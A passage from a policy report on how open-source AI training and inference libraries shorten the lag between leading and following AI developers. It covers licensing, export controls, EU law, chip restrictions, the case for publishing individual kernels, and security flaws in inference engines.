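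The copying took at most about four months from DeepSeek's first releases of 2025, and probably closer to two, since the April statement dates the main batch to a few weeks earlier. But DeepSeek supplied many of the parts. The SGLang team credits much of its gain in input speed to DeepGEMM and to DeepSeek's method of overlapping communication with calculation. DeepSeek had published only the design of the overlap, so the team had to write the code and fix a problem that could leave chips idle. The result shows how fast outsiders can rebuild a system with its owner's help, and they might have needed much longer if DeepSeek had kept everything secret.

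### Day-0 support for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek also promised in its April statement to work with outside engineers before each new model came out, so that free software could run the model well from the first day. On the day V4 launched in April 2026, SGLang could run it and the reinforcement-learning library Miles could train it further. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, thanked DeepSeek for collaborating on the launch.

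V4's design was so new that the developers of Miles had to rebuild most of the model's operations for training. They adapted some kernels that slime's developers had written for GLM-5, so work on one Chinese laboratory's model shortened the wait to train another's. Their test run with the smaller version of V4 used only 32 GB300 chips. A follower could start trying to improve V4 almost as soon as it could download the model, without first writing the training software.

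A library can support a model on day 0 without running it efficiently. vLLM described its version as an initial release with further optimization under way. LMSYS compared SGLang with another, unnamed free engine. On the larger V4 model, that engine got about 1.2 tokens from each pass of speculative decoding, while SGLang got about 2.5. The other engine also failed to finish prompts of more than 200,000 tokens in the time allowed. LMSYS has an interest in the result, and it warned that it might have missed settings that would have helped the other engine.

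SGLang itself had a lot of room to improve. PyTorch reported a fivefold gain on V4, partly from better settings for each level of demand. The infrastructure lag was therefore close to zero for running V4 at all, but weeks or months for running it cheaply.

### Six weeks to match DeepInfer

DeepSeek released its next model, V4.1 Flash, on September 9, 2026, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Simpson puts vLLM within 6% of DeepSeek's own engine at generating text, and links that figure to a vLLM post dated October 23, 44 days after the release.

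vLLM may have reached that speed sooner. DeepSeek published its engine, DeepInfer, only on October 20, so outsiders had little chance to compare the two before then. On the other hand, DeepSeek must have had a working engine before it launched the model, so counting from the launch makes the lag look shorter than it was.

The comparison also covers only part of what a large service needs. According to *DeepInfer* (2026), DeepSeek left out the system that stores and reuses the KV cache for live traffic, the code for running prefill and decode on separate machines, and the load balancer for copies of the model. The published version runs only V4.1 Flash, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. *DeepInfer* recommends vLLM or SGLang to teams that need to serve the model now.

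The missing cache system could matter far more than 6%. DeepSeek's off-peak price per million input tokens is $0.15 if it has to process them and $0.003 if they are already cached. An agent's 88,000-token request would cost 1.3 cents with nothing cached and 0.16 cents with 90% cached. DeepSeek's costs may differ from its prices, but a follower without a comparable cache would find it hard to match those prices.

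DeepSeek has described how its cache works. 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* reports that the cache keeps agents' sessions for three days and chatbot conversations for seven, using roughly 110 petabytes of storage. An engineer could build a similar system from that description, though a small company might not be able to afford the storage. vLLM has since added its own way to move the cache to ordinary memory and disk. DeepSeek also plans to publish the inference code for its future models in DeepInfer, which could further shorten the infrastructure lag for anyone using those models.

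Free engines have also caught up with proprietary ones at some hosting companies. *vLLM Tops the Artificial Analysis Leaderboard*, written by vLLM's developers, reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to run DeepSeek V3.2 at up to 230 tokens per second for each user, more than four times the speed most other hosts reported. The test took place in spring 2026, about five months after the model's release. The developers write that proprietary engines used to be faster. The leaderboard ranks hosts by speed for each user and does not account for cost.

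DeepSeek is itself a follower, and the hosts in that ranking only run other companies' models. These cases show that free software can come close to a follower's private software within weeks or months. They are weak evidence about the infrastructure lag behind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which don't publish comparable timings or code.

### A simple model of the lag

Besides software, a follower's lag depends on its own research and on what it learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these two factors in an economic model of how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. In the model, knowledge that spreads from the leader, called "diffusion", closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer.

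Gan doesn't discuss libraries, but a simplified version of the model can include them. Suppose the leader advances by g points a month on some scale of capability. The follower's own work adds r points a month, and diffusion closes a share d of the gap G. The gap then changes each month by

g − r − dG

It stops changing when G = (g − r)/d. The leader needed G/g months to cover that distance, so the follower's steady lag in months is

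lag = (1 − r/g)/d

If g is 10, r is 4 and d is 0.1, the gap settles at 60 points. Diffusion then gives the follower 6 points a month, which with its own 4 matches the leader's 10. The lag is six months. If a better library raises r to 5, the gap settles at 50 points and the lag at five months.

Libraries can also raise d. A published method is easier to copy when someone has already written fast code for it, as DeepGEMM and DeepEP did for parts of DeepSeek's system. The table gives the lag in months for several values of each:

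| Follower's own speed as a share of the leader's (r/g) | d = 0.08 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Raising d from 0.10 to 0.12 shortens the lag by one month, as does raising r/g from 0.4 to 0.5. If losing every free library halved a follower's own speed, r/g, from 0.4 to 0.2 and lowered d from 0.10 to 0.08, its lag would grow from six months to ten. These values are guesses, but one new release would have a much smaller effect than all the libraries together.

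The lag shortens gradually after r rises from 4 to 5. It falls from 6 months to about 5.5 in the first seven months and takes roughly two years to get close to 5.

Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power put into it. On that assumption, raising r by a quarter takes about 56% more effective computing power, such as from raising utilization from 20% to 31%. Doubling utilization would raise r by about 41% and cut the lag from 6 months to 4.3 if the leader gained nothing. This reduction is far smaller than the eight months implied by the estimate Carlsmith uses, because here the follower learns a lot from the leader and extra computing power has diminishing returns.

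The same library saves a little more time if the leader pauses. The follower then catches up after

ln(1 + dG/r)/d

months. A follower that starts 60 points behind needs 9.2 months when r is 4 and 7.9 months when r is 5. Both are longer than the original six-month lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes, which leaves the follower to cover the last part mostly by its own work.

### When the leader benefits too

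Suppose a library speeds up the leader and the follower by 10% each. Then r/g stays at 0.4 and the steady lag stays at six months, but the leader would reach a level 100 points above its current one in 9.1 months instead of 10, and the follower would reach that level in about 15 months instead of 16.

In this case, the number of developers who have dangerous AI soon after the leader wouldn't change, but there would be about a month less for safety research. An organization deciding whether to publish a kernel therefore needs to know who would use it, which can't be determined from the measured lag.

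If the library raises only the leader's speed by 10%, the lag grows from 6 months to about 6.4. The follower still reaches a given level sooner than it would without the library, because it can learn more from a faster leader. The lag can therefore widen even as everyone progresses faster.

The model's numbers are only illustrative. A d of 0.1 is close to Gan's 10.6% a month, but Gan chose that figure to make the model reproduce an assumed six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time. In Gan's main calculation, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. A simpler version with constant speeds gives 94% for a lag of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight. Measured lags vary at least as widely as these, so they aren't enough to determine how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, let alone from libraries.

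Progress is also smooth in the model, but laboratories release AI models every few months, and an advance such as reasoning can suddenly put a leader well ahead.

### Separating the libraries from everything else

None of these studies measures how much of the catching up is due to the libraries. The lag measurements combine the effects of software, computing power, data, staff and distillation, and Gan's diffusion term covers everything a follower learns from the leader.

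Changes in the lag over time are little help in measuring the libraries' effect. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four while free engines kept getting faster. That could mean the libraries do little for followers, that they help leaders just as much, or that leaders pulled ahead for some other reason.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower, with roughly a tenth of the computation. A faster training library doesn't reduce the number of operations a model needs, so it can't directly explain this difference in computation. Better methods, better data and distillation are more likely explanations. The libraries may still have helped indirectly by making mixture-of-experts designs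 practical to train.

Researchers could measure the direct effect with an experiment. They would give 30 teams the same chips, the same data and a test score to reach, and assign each team at random to one of three sets of software:

- current versions of the free libraries
- versions from a year earlier
- PyTorch and the chip maker's toolkit alone.

The researchers would then compare how many days and chip-hours each team needed, including the time spent finding bugs. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of a year's improvements, and adding the third would show the value of having training libraries at all. AI agents could replace some of the human teams, which would make the experiment much cheaper to repeat. But the agents may have memorized code from libraries they are not supposed to use, so the researchers would have to check for copying.

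This would give an estimate of how much the libraries speed up one project, which is only part of r. A real follower may spend most of its time waiting for chips or preparing data. To estimate the effect on the lag itself, researchers could use the fact that new library features often work on some chips months before others. Followers that train on supported chips would form group A, and followers on other chips group B. The effect of the feature would be

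(A's lag after − A's lag before) − (B's lag after − B's lag before)

Suppose A's average lag falls from 7 months to 5 while B's falls from 8 to 7.5. The estimated reduction is then 1.5 months. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a slow year for the leaders.

The comparison would be misleading if the two groups' lags were already changing differently before the feature arrived, so researchers would need to check that they had moved together until then. Developers choose their chips, and a company that can get NVIDIA's newest ones may be improving faster for other reasons. Some followers in group B might also switch chips to get the feature, or copy it.

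There may not be enough followers either. Five well-known open-weight models in Raschka's data had lags of 64 to 175 days at release. With that much variation, a study would need roughly 35 releases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-month effect. It would probably have to include many smaller developers, whose lags are longer and harder to measure.

Even a large study of followers would miss any benefit to the leaders, because it compares followers only with each other. To find out whether a library narrows the lag or just speeds up leaders and followers alike, researchers would also need records from the leading laboratories of which free software they use and how much time it saves them.

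## Whether the libraries can be restricted or charged for

New license terms or prices can apply only to later versions of the libraries. Followers already run vLLM, SGLang and Megatron-LM on their own machines, under licenses that let them keep, change and share the code. New terms or charges would therefore shrink the subsidy only as fast as the existing versions lose their value.

### Restrictive licenses

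A library's owner could publish the next version under a license that forbids, say, training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That version would not be open source in the usual sense. The standard definition, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists point by point, doesn't allow a license to discriminate against groups of people or "fields of endeavor".

Users who disliked the new terms could maintain the last free version themselves, as some companies did when Hugging Face restricted its inference engine. A follower that trains a familiar kind of model could use an old training library for a long time. A company that wants to run next month's open-weight model needs new code, but could get it from a rival engine. The restriction would have little effect unless both vLLM and SGLang adopted it.

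The license would also be hard to enforce. A training run on a company's own servers leaves no public record of the software it used, and the library's owner might have to sue in a foreign court. The developer the owner was worried about might ignore the license, even though a university would probably obey it.

### Delayed release

An organization could instead delay publishing its most valuable speedups, which would not require changing the license. DeepSeek in effect did this by publishing DeepInfer six weeks after the model DeepInfer was built to run, although there is no sign that it did so for safety.

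If a follower spends $1 million a month on chips and a new kernel would let each chip do 20% more work, the same work would cost $833,000 a month with the kernel. A six-month delay in getting it would therefore cost the follower about $1 million. The follower could spend part of that money on having AI agents look for the speedup, so a delay would work best for a kernel containing an idea that agents are unlikely to find.

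The organization also has to maintain and test its private kernel alone during the delay. In a shared project, a single contributor can end the delay by publishing an equivalent kernel, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to do so.

If a leading laboratory withholds a kernel but keeps using it, its followers fall further behind while it moves as fast as before. People who fear a crowded race would welcome that, but it does very little for those who mainly want more time for safety research, because the leader reaches a dangerous model just as soon.

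### Fees and taxes

A paid engine can charge only for its advantage over the best free one. If the paid engine is 5% faster and a customer's chips cost $1 million a year, the customer saves about $50,000 and won't pay more than that.

No such fee would cover harm to other people, but a government could add that to the price with a tax. A tax on the libraries would be hard to set because one download may serve a student's laptop or 10,000 chips, and nobody could work out the right rate without knowing how many months a library saves. Taxing chip time would be simpler, but it would make efficient libraries more attractive. At 10 cents per chip-hour, the tax on the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would be $880,000 at 20% utilization and $440,000 at 40%. A tax per operation would not add this incentive, but someone would have to count the operations inside the company's machines.

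Charging for a library can also bring legal duties in the European Union. *Article 25* of the EU's AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one for sorting job applications, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its software components. The agreement specifies the information and technical help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. *Recital 89*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, only encourages these exempt suppliers to document their work.

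Suppliers can lose this exemption by making money from the component. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, charging for technical support counts as making money, as does charging for the component itself. A paid engine would clearly lose the exemption, and the free version of an engine might too if its maker sells support for it. However, the recital says that posting code in an open repository doesn't count as making money. The duties for systems like the one that sorts job applications were postponed and don't start until December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

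The Act has another exemption, for whole AI systems with open-source licenses. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke (2026), this exemption excludes high-risk systems and those covered by the Act's articles on banned practices and transparency. The exemption probably matters little to libraries, since an inference engine without a model doesn't really count as an AI system.

None of these provisions puts a price on AI capability. If a laboratory used PyTorch to train the most capable model in the world, the laboratory would have duties because of the model, but PyTorch's developers would not even have to provide documentation.

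### American export rules

The Export Administration Regulations determine which goods, software and technical knowledge need a license to leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists published software among the things they don't cover. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, as it appeared in the government's online text (eCFR) in August 2026, software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, so a company in Beijing can download vLLM without anyone needing an export license.

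The government has narrowed this exclusion before. The rules still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could try to add training libraries, but unlike a gun file, they have more than one use. A kernel that multiplies matrices for a dangerous model can also do so for a weather forecast. Restricting the libraries also wouldn't remove the copies already abroad.

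A restrictive software license could accidentally weaken the exclusion, because a library might no longer count as published if its license limited who may pass the code on. A kernel that an American company shares only with a Chinese partner may not count as published either, but the company wouldn't necessarily need an export license, because most controls apply to listed items, certain countries or certain buyers.

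In June 2026, Commerce used export rules to order Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that Commerce had previously advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted selected partners from the restriction on Mythos, and according to Lawfare it has since reversed its ban on Fable 5.

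Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order. One applies only to items "subject to the EAR", which excludes published libraries. The other lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it might allow the department to restrict published libraries. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

An earlier rule also did not cover published work. In January 2025, BIS announced controls on the parameters of some advanced closed models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that open-weight models were exempt, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

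### CSET's early warning

The case against controls on libraries predates all of these orders. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared a general AI library to a "machinist shop" where people make specialized tools. Flynn argued that export controls would not stop libraries from spreading, because most were already public and the companies that owned them wanted as many people as possible to use them. Unlike sellers of expensive software, these companies had no reason to fight copying.

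Flynn also expected controls to do harm. Work on the libraries takes place in online communities, which would carry on in other countries while American developers struggled to take part. Foreign researchers might leave the United States, small companies would find it hardest to comply, and the government would lose the goodwill of AI researchers who believe in sharing their work.

Later events support the argument that controls would be ineffective. Chinese companies now write libraries as well as use them, and both vLLM and SGLang have adopted methods from DeepSeek. Controls that separated American and Chinese developers would therefore also deprive American users of some improvements. The prediction that controls would cause harm is untested because the United States never imposed them.

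In the brief, Flynn assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task, but a language model can do many. The same library can therefore help someone build a much more powerful system than Flynn had in mind, which makes the libraries more important but no easier to control.

### The 2026 debate in Washington

The United States came close to restricting open models in the summer of 2026. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models at a much lower price. Officials accused Moonshot of training it on an Anthropic model's answers, which Moonshot denied.

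Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, which would require exporters to get a license to supply them. They had also considered warning American companies about the security risks, making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and using supply-chain rules against the models. Officials who wanted to protect innovation stopped all these efforts, but Kimi K3 revived them.

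The new round of proposals went further. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting, lists sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones.

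Other technology companies objected in an open letter dated July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original PDF has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. A week later, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counted 35 companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on August 2, with OpenAI among the later signers.

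Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed the letter, describes it as a warning against restricting open-source software too much. But the letter defends open-weight models and cites open-source software mainly as a successful precedent. It doesn't mention training libraries or inference engines, though it asks the government to invest in shared "datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks", which could make the subsidy larger. Some signatories had money at stake, since open models can increase sales of NVIDIA's chips, as Shepard (2026) points out.

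The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The matter may not be settled, because a source had told Axios in August that limits on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

None of the measures reported that summer targeted libraries. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop it from downloading vLLM, because published software falls outside the export rules. If sanctions banned dealings in both directions, vLLM's American maintainers might also have to end their pre-launch work with Moonshot's engineers.

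An older bill is worded broadly enough that it could cover libraries. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would ban trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property. MeriTalk (2025) reports that the ban includes any components needed to build the technology. Read literally, the ban could keep DeepSeek's kernels out of vLLM and stop American developers from sending PyTorch code to China. The bill has not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*.

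### Judging each component separately

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma blame some of the confusion in such debates on the habit of calling AI either open or closed. They think this habit makes policy look like an all-or-nothing choice, so officials seriously consider bans. They divide an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code and model weights, and want policymakers to judge the openness of each separately. They write that governments in the past tried to restrict only narrow kinds of open-source code, such as strong encryption and tools for decrypting DVDs.

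A government could apply this approach to Kimi K3 by testing or restricting its weights but not the engines that run them. But Nobel and colleagues list the components' effects on one another as one difficulty with their approach. A faster engine, for example, makes every published model cheaper to use, including for crime. Just Security calls for all capable models to pass safety tests before they enter the American market. Testers could run each model on the engines people use, since Pape and colleagues found that the engine alone can change how well a model's safeguards hold.

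### Limiting computing power instead

Governments can restrict chips more easily than code because chips can't be downloaded. Flynn recommended starting with the equipment that makes chips. One company made the most advanced machines for printing circuits, producing a few dozen a year and selling them for $116 million each. Flynn warned that controlling only the chips would encourage China to make its own. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own processors, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

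The United States later restricted both chips and equipment, and NVIDIA designed weaker chips for China that complied with the rules. One of them is the H20. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how the Chinese company Ant Group tuned SGLang to run DeepSeek R1 on it. They compare it with the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market:

| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
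| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 296 teraFLOP/s | 1,979 teraFLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 148 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,352 GB/s |
| Links between chips in a server | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but reads memory 19% faster. This makes it poor at prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but quite good at decode, where chips mostly wait for memory. At 8 bits, a parameter takes one byte to read and two operations per token to use. Ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic takes as long as reading when the number of tokens sharing each reading is

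n = peak speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

n is 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H800. With fewer than 37 tokens per reading, the H20 should generate text slightly faster than the H800. With several hundred, the H800 is up to 6.7 times as fast. In a mixture-of-experts model like R1, the tokens spread over many experts, so a batch needs more users before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Ant's engineers adapted the software to these strengths and weaknesses. Using 8-bit attention raised decode throughput by 16.9% with 56 requests per chip. Sending data during calculations added another 8–10% with 20 to 56 requests. A matrix kernel that works in smaller pieces helped most with very small batches, where the gain was about 8%. The final system generated 714 tokens per second per chip with 48 requests per chip. An earlier SGLang test on H100s reached about 2,800, but with shorter prompts and different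 settings. Zhang and colleagues plan to publish the improvements, so other H20 owners could use them for free.

The amount of useful computing that a developer gets is

number of chips × peak speed × utilization

A chip restriction reduces the number of chips a developer can get or their peak speed, but better software can offset this by raising utilization. A developer that loses half its chips but raises utilization from 20% to 40% recovers the whole loss. Developers outside the restriction can use the same library, though, so the library may not narrow the gap with them.

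Software can't make up for the H20's slow arithmetic in training. Even at 100% utilization, which is impossible to reach, an H20 does only as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 at 15%. The 70-billion-parameter run, which takes 4.4 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, would take 11.8 million on H20s at 100%.

Utilization also matters in designing a limit. If a treaty caps the number of chips, better libraries let developers do more within the cap. They don't help a developer stay under a cap on total operations, such as the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, but they make it easier to exceed one in secret.

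Libraries can also weaken a chip restriction by making other chips easier to use. According to PyTorch, the PyTorch Foundation announced Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the chipmaker Cambricon as new members, alongside Huawei, at its conference in Shanghai on September 8–9, 2026. Cambricon contributes to several parts of PyTorch, including its compiler and its tools for training on many chips. Speakers from Inferact and RadixArk, the startups behind vLLM and SGLang, presented their engines at the conference.

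The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and Cambricon in 2022. Their engineers can still download PyTorch, and the export rules also exclude material distributed freely at open conferences. If PyTorch runs well on Cambricon's chips, a Chinese developer can switch to them without rewriting its models, so losing access to NVIDIA's chips does less damage. Cambricon still has to get enough chips made, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Chinese factories can make.

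## What one organization's contribution changes

An organization with a faster kernel ready to publish doesn't have to decide whether open-source AI libraries are good for the world. It has to decide about one kernel, and four quantities matter for that decision:

- how much the contribution speeds up its users' work
- how soon others would have supplied the same thing
- who gains most from it
- how much it adds to safety research.

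If others would soon have done the same work, the contribution has high displacement, and publishing it changes little.

### A kernel that is 5% faster

Suppose a kernel raises throughput by 5%, and someone else would have published an equally fast one two months later. Its users have 5% more effective computing power for those two months, and after that they have what they would have had anyway.

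In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, sales take

9 months × log₂(1.05) = 0.63 months

or about 19 days, to grow by 5%. Other measures of growth give slightly shorter times. The world's total AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which makes 5% worth 15 days. Capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates. By that measure, 5% is worth 12 days.

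The users lose their advantage when the other kernel appears and keep only the extra work they did in the meantime, which is 5% of 61 days, or about 3 days of computing. It therefore doesn't follow that dangerous AI arrives 19 days sooner.

Even 3 days overstates the gain for most users, because only part of their progress depends on how fast their chips run this kernel. Suppose that part is half for developers trailing the leading laboratories and a tenth for safety researchers, who run smaller experiments and spend more time thinking about the results. The developers then gain 1.5 days and the safety researchers gain 0.3 days.

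Christiano's formula, safety progress minus X times acceleration, can weigh one against the other. Here the result is positive if X is below 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. The table varies the assumptions:

| Kernel | Developers gain | Safety research gains | Publish if X is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% faster, others two months behind | 1.5 days | 0.3 days | 0.2 |
| 5% faster, others two weeks behind | 0.35 days | 0.07 days | 0.2 |
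| 5% faster, others a year behind | 9.1 days | 1.8 days | 0.2 |
| 20% faster, others two months behind | 6.1 days | 1.2 days | 0.2 |
| As in the first row, but it speeds up half of safety research | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 1 |
| As in the first row, but it speeds up only 1% of developers' work | 0.03 days | 0.3 days | 10 |

A larger speedup or a longer wait for the rival kernel multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so neither affects whether the kernel should be published. That depends only on who uses the kernel and on X, which compares the harm of a day of acceleration with the benefit of a day of safety progress. Someone who considers the two equal (X = 1) would withhold a general kernel but publish one that mostly helps safety researchers.

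Displacement still determines how much the decision matters. If others are two weeks behind, publishing the kernel gives safety research less than two hours. At $500,000 a year, three months of an engineer's time costs $125,000, so the organization could probably put that time to better use, whatever its X is.

The estimate of 1.5 days is probably also too high, because a kernel usually suits only certain chips and models. If this one runs on a tenth of the followers' computing, they gain less than four hours. If research speeds up with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, that gain would be halved. But the effect could last longer than two months if other engineers build on the kernel and make their own improvements sooner as a result.

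### Who gains, and how soon others would act

If the leading laboratories already have private kernels as fast as the one an organization is considering publishing, its publication won't help them. Someone who mainly fears the first dangerous AI system can then count the acceleration as zero and publish, but someone who fears many developers having such systems has to count the full gain to developers behind the leaders.

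Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. A kernel that everyone used would speed up both countries' chips equally and leave that ratio unchanged. But if half of the American chips already ran private software as good as the kernel, the ratio of effective computing power would start at about 7.4 to 1. Publishing the kernel would lower it to 7.2 to 1, two months before the rival kernel would have done so.

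Past improvements give some idea of how soon others would match a contribution. vLLM's developers raised throughput with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.3-fold in three weeks, which at an even pace is a 5% gain about every 15 hours. They also release a new version every two weeks, according to Simpson. For a popular new model on NVIDIA's chips, two months is therefore a long time for a kernel that raises throughput by 5% to go unmatched.

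Less popular work waits longer. Simpson also reports that PyTorch's contributors closed more than 3,000 open issues in one month, clearing a long-standing backlog in TorchScript, an older part of the library. Some of these issues may have been closed without being fixed.

### Security repairs

Security fixes add almost nothing to throughput, and users can't rely on someone else to make them quickly. In April, The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw in SGLang that let attackers take over a server by publishing a model with code hidden in its chat template, the text that lays out a conversation in the form the model expects. SGLang would run the code when the server received a certain type of request.

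CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to developers, recommended replacing one component with its restricted version. The replacement might change only a line or two of code, but the center received no reply or patch before the flaw became public. vLLM's developers had fixed the same kind of flaw in their engine several months earlier.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) disclosed three more flaws in SGLang in May. CERT/CC had notified the maintainers 46 days earlier and again received no response. On July 30, it published another six flaws, still unpatched, though the maintainers had begun to replace the code behind some of them. One of the six let an outsider copy all of a model's parameters if the operator had not set access keys.

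A lack of money probably didn't delay SGLang's security fixes, because RadixArk, the company behind it, raised $100 million in 2026. RadixArk's customers and investors can see speed improvements in benchmarks, but they notice a missing fix only after an attack. An outside organization that wrote and tested such fixes might therefore get them into SGLang months earlier, provided the maintainers found time to review them.

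These repairs can also appeal to people who want to hold back. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets the result of an expensive training run for free. Preventing the theft slows the spread of capability, which publishing a kernel speeds up.

vLLM's developers respond faster but still have plenty to repair. In February 2026, NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, listed one that began with a broken image. vLLM's error message revealed an address in the server's memory, which cut the number of places an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about 8. With a second flaw in the software that decodes images, the attacker could then run any program on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the problem critical because the attacker needed no password, and several of Red Hat's own products contained the affected code.

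Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed this problem but had another, according to the security company Rapid7. Users can tell vLLM not to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but vLLM's own files for two models ignored that setting. Developers had already fixed the same mistake twice in other parts of vLLM. In June, NVD (2026) listed a flaw that let a malicious model run code if the operator had started Python in a mode that skips some checks. Every new model brings new code, and developers rushing to support it on release day probably have little time to look at old mistakes.

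Publishing a fix is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analyzed fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. If a fix enters vLLM's public code the day after a release, users might wait almost two weeks for the next version unless the maintainers issue an emergency release. Paying someone to prepare emergency releases could therefore be worth more than finding another flaw.

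### A safer file format

Safetensors is a file format for models' parameters. PyTorch traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers, so anyone who opened a malicious file could lose control of their computer. Hugging Face, whose website lets anyone upload a model, developed safetensors to hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

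Before making the safetensors format a default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered an outside audit. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues spent two person-weeks on it and reported ten problems, none of high severity, in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). For example, the library accepted extra data at the end of a file, so an attacker could make a file that two programs would read as different models. The auditors also wanted a more exact definition of the format and more tests with deliberately bad files.

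EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. That is true of the format, but the auditors also warned about a tool for converting old PyTorch files, because it has to open the old file first and a malicious file could run code when opened.

At $500,000 a year, two person-weeks of auditing cost about $19,000, though a security company would charge more. By April 2026, tens of thousands of models used safetensors, and it was the default on Hugging Face's website, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Few contributions can have protected so many people for so little money. The audit didn't achieve this alone, since Hugging Face wrote the library and controlled the website where most people got their models.

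Speed also helped the format spread. EleutherAI reported that safetensors files loaded about 100 times as fast as files in the old format on an ordinary processor. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this speedup is a capabilities externality, but a small one, because loading a model takes little time compared with running it.

A safe format protects people only if their software rejects the unsafe one. One of the SGLang flaws from July 2026 arose because the engine, three years after the audit, still accepted old pickle files when it updated a model's parameters. A safe format for the parameters also does nothing about the malicious chat templates, which were text that came with the model.

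### Tools for testing and inspecting models

Britain's AISI published its testing framework Inspect in May 2024. Each test combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. The solver can give the model tools and an isolated computer to use them on. Testers can run the same test on a commercial model or an open-weight model in vLLM, so one group can easily repeat another's work.

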